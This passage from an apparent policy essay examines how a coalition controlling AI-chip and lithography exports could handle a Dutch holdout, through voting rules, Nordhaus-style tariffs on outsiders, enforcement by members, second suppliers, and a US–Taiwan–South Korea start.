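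Washington would probably object that allies could then block a control it considered vital to its security. If it kept the right to act alone in such cases, the Dutch vote would matter much less. The two governments would have to decide which controls the United States could impose without a vote, and they are already arguing about a similar question.

### Penalties for outsiders

The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with countries outside it. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus studied a broader penalty, a small tariff on all imports from outsiders. In his model, coalitions without penalties achieved little, but the tariff could produce a large and stable coalition if the club did not require very costly emissions cuts.

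Such a tariff works when outsiders need the members' markets more than the members need the outsiders' goods. It may fail against a chokepoint state on the products that matter, since a tariff on Dutch lithography machines would raise the cost of building American chip factories. Members could tax unrelated Dutch exports instead, but the EU would then treat the dispute as one with all of Europe and could retaliate.

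The model also omits an enforcement problem. A government that joins to escape a tariff has little interest in making the controls work, yet its own officials would inspect shipments. The coalition could tie tariff removal to results, as the MATCH Act would do with export licences, but only if it could detect lenient enforcement. Penalties are probably safest against states whose participation is useful but whose inspectors the coalition does not rely on.

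### Second suppliers and a start without the holdout

If members cannot agree with a supplier, they can pay to create another. This would take years for lithography, and any new supplier's government would also have to agree to a ban on sales to China. The San Francisco Declaration already contains a mild form of this remedy, since its signatories agree that they need to reduce excessive dependencies by diversifying their supply. They probably have Chinese minerals in mind, but the Dutch or the South Koreans could reasonably read the same words as a plan to replace their companies. To keep them in, the coalition might have to promise to continue buying from them for some years, which would reduce the savings from having a substitute.

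A coalition can start sooner if it doesn't wait for the holdout. The United States, Taiwan and South Korea together control most of the design, manufacturing and memory for AI processors, so they could agree without the Netherlands on who may buy the finished processors. Existing factories would keep running on their current machines, provided that ASML continued to service those machines. The coalition could begin enforcing its rules while it negotiated with the Dutch government over chipmaking machines.

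The weakness of this approach is that China could meanwhile keep buying ASML's older machines and use them to make its own processors, so the controls on finished chips would matter less each year. The founders would eventually need Dutch help to slow Chinese production, and by then a ban on new machines would achieve less than it would at the start.
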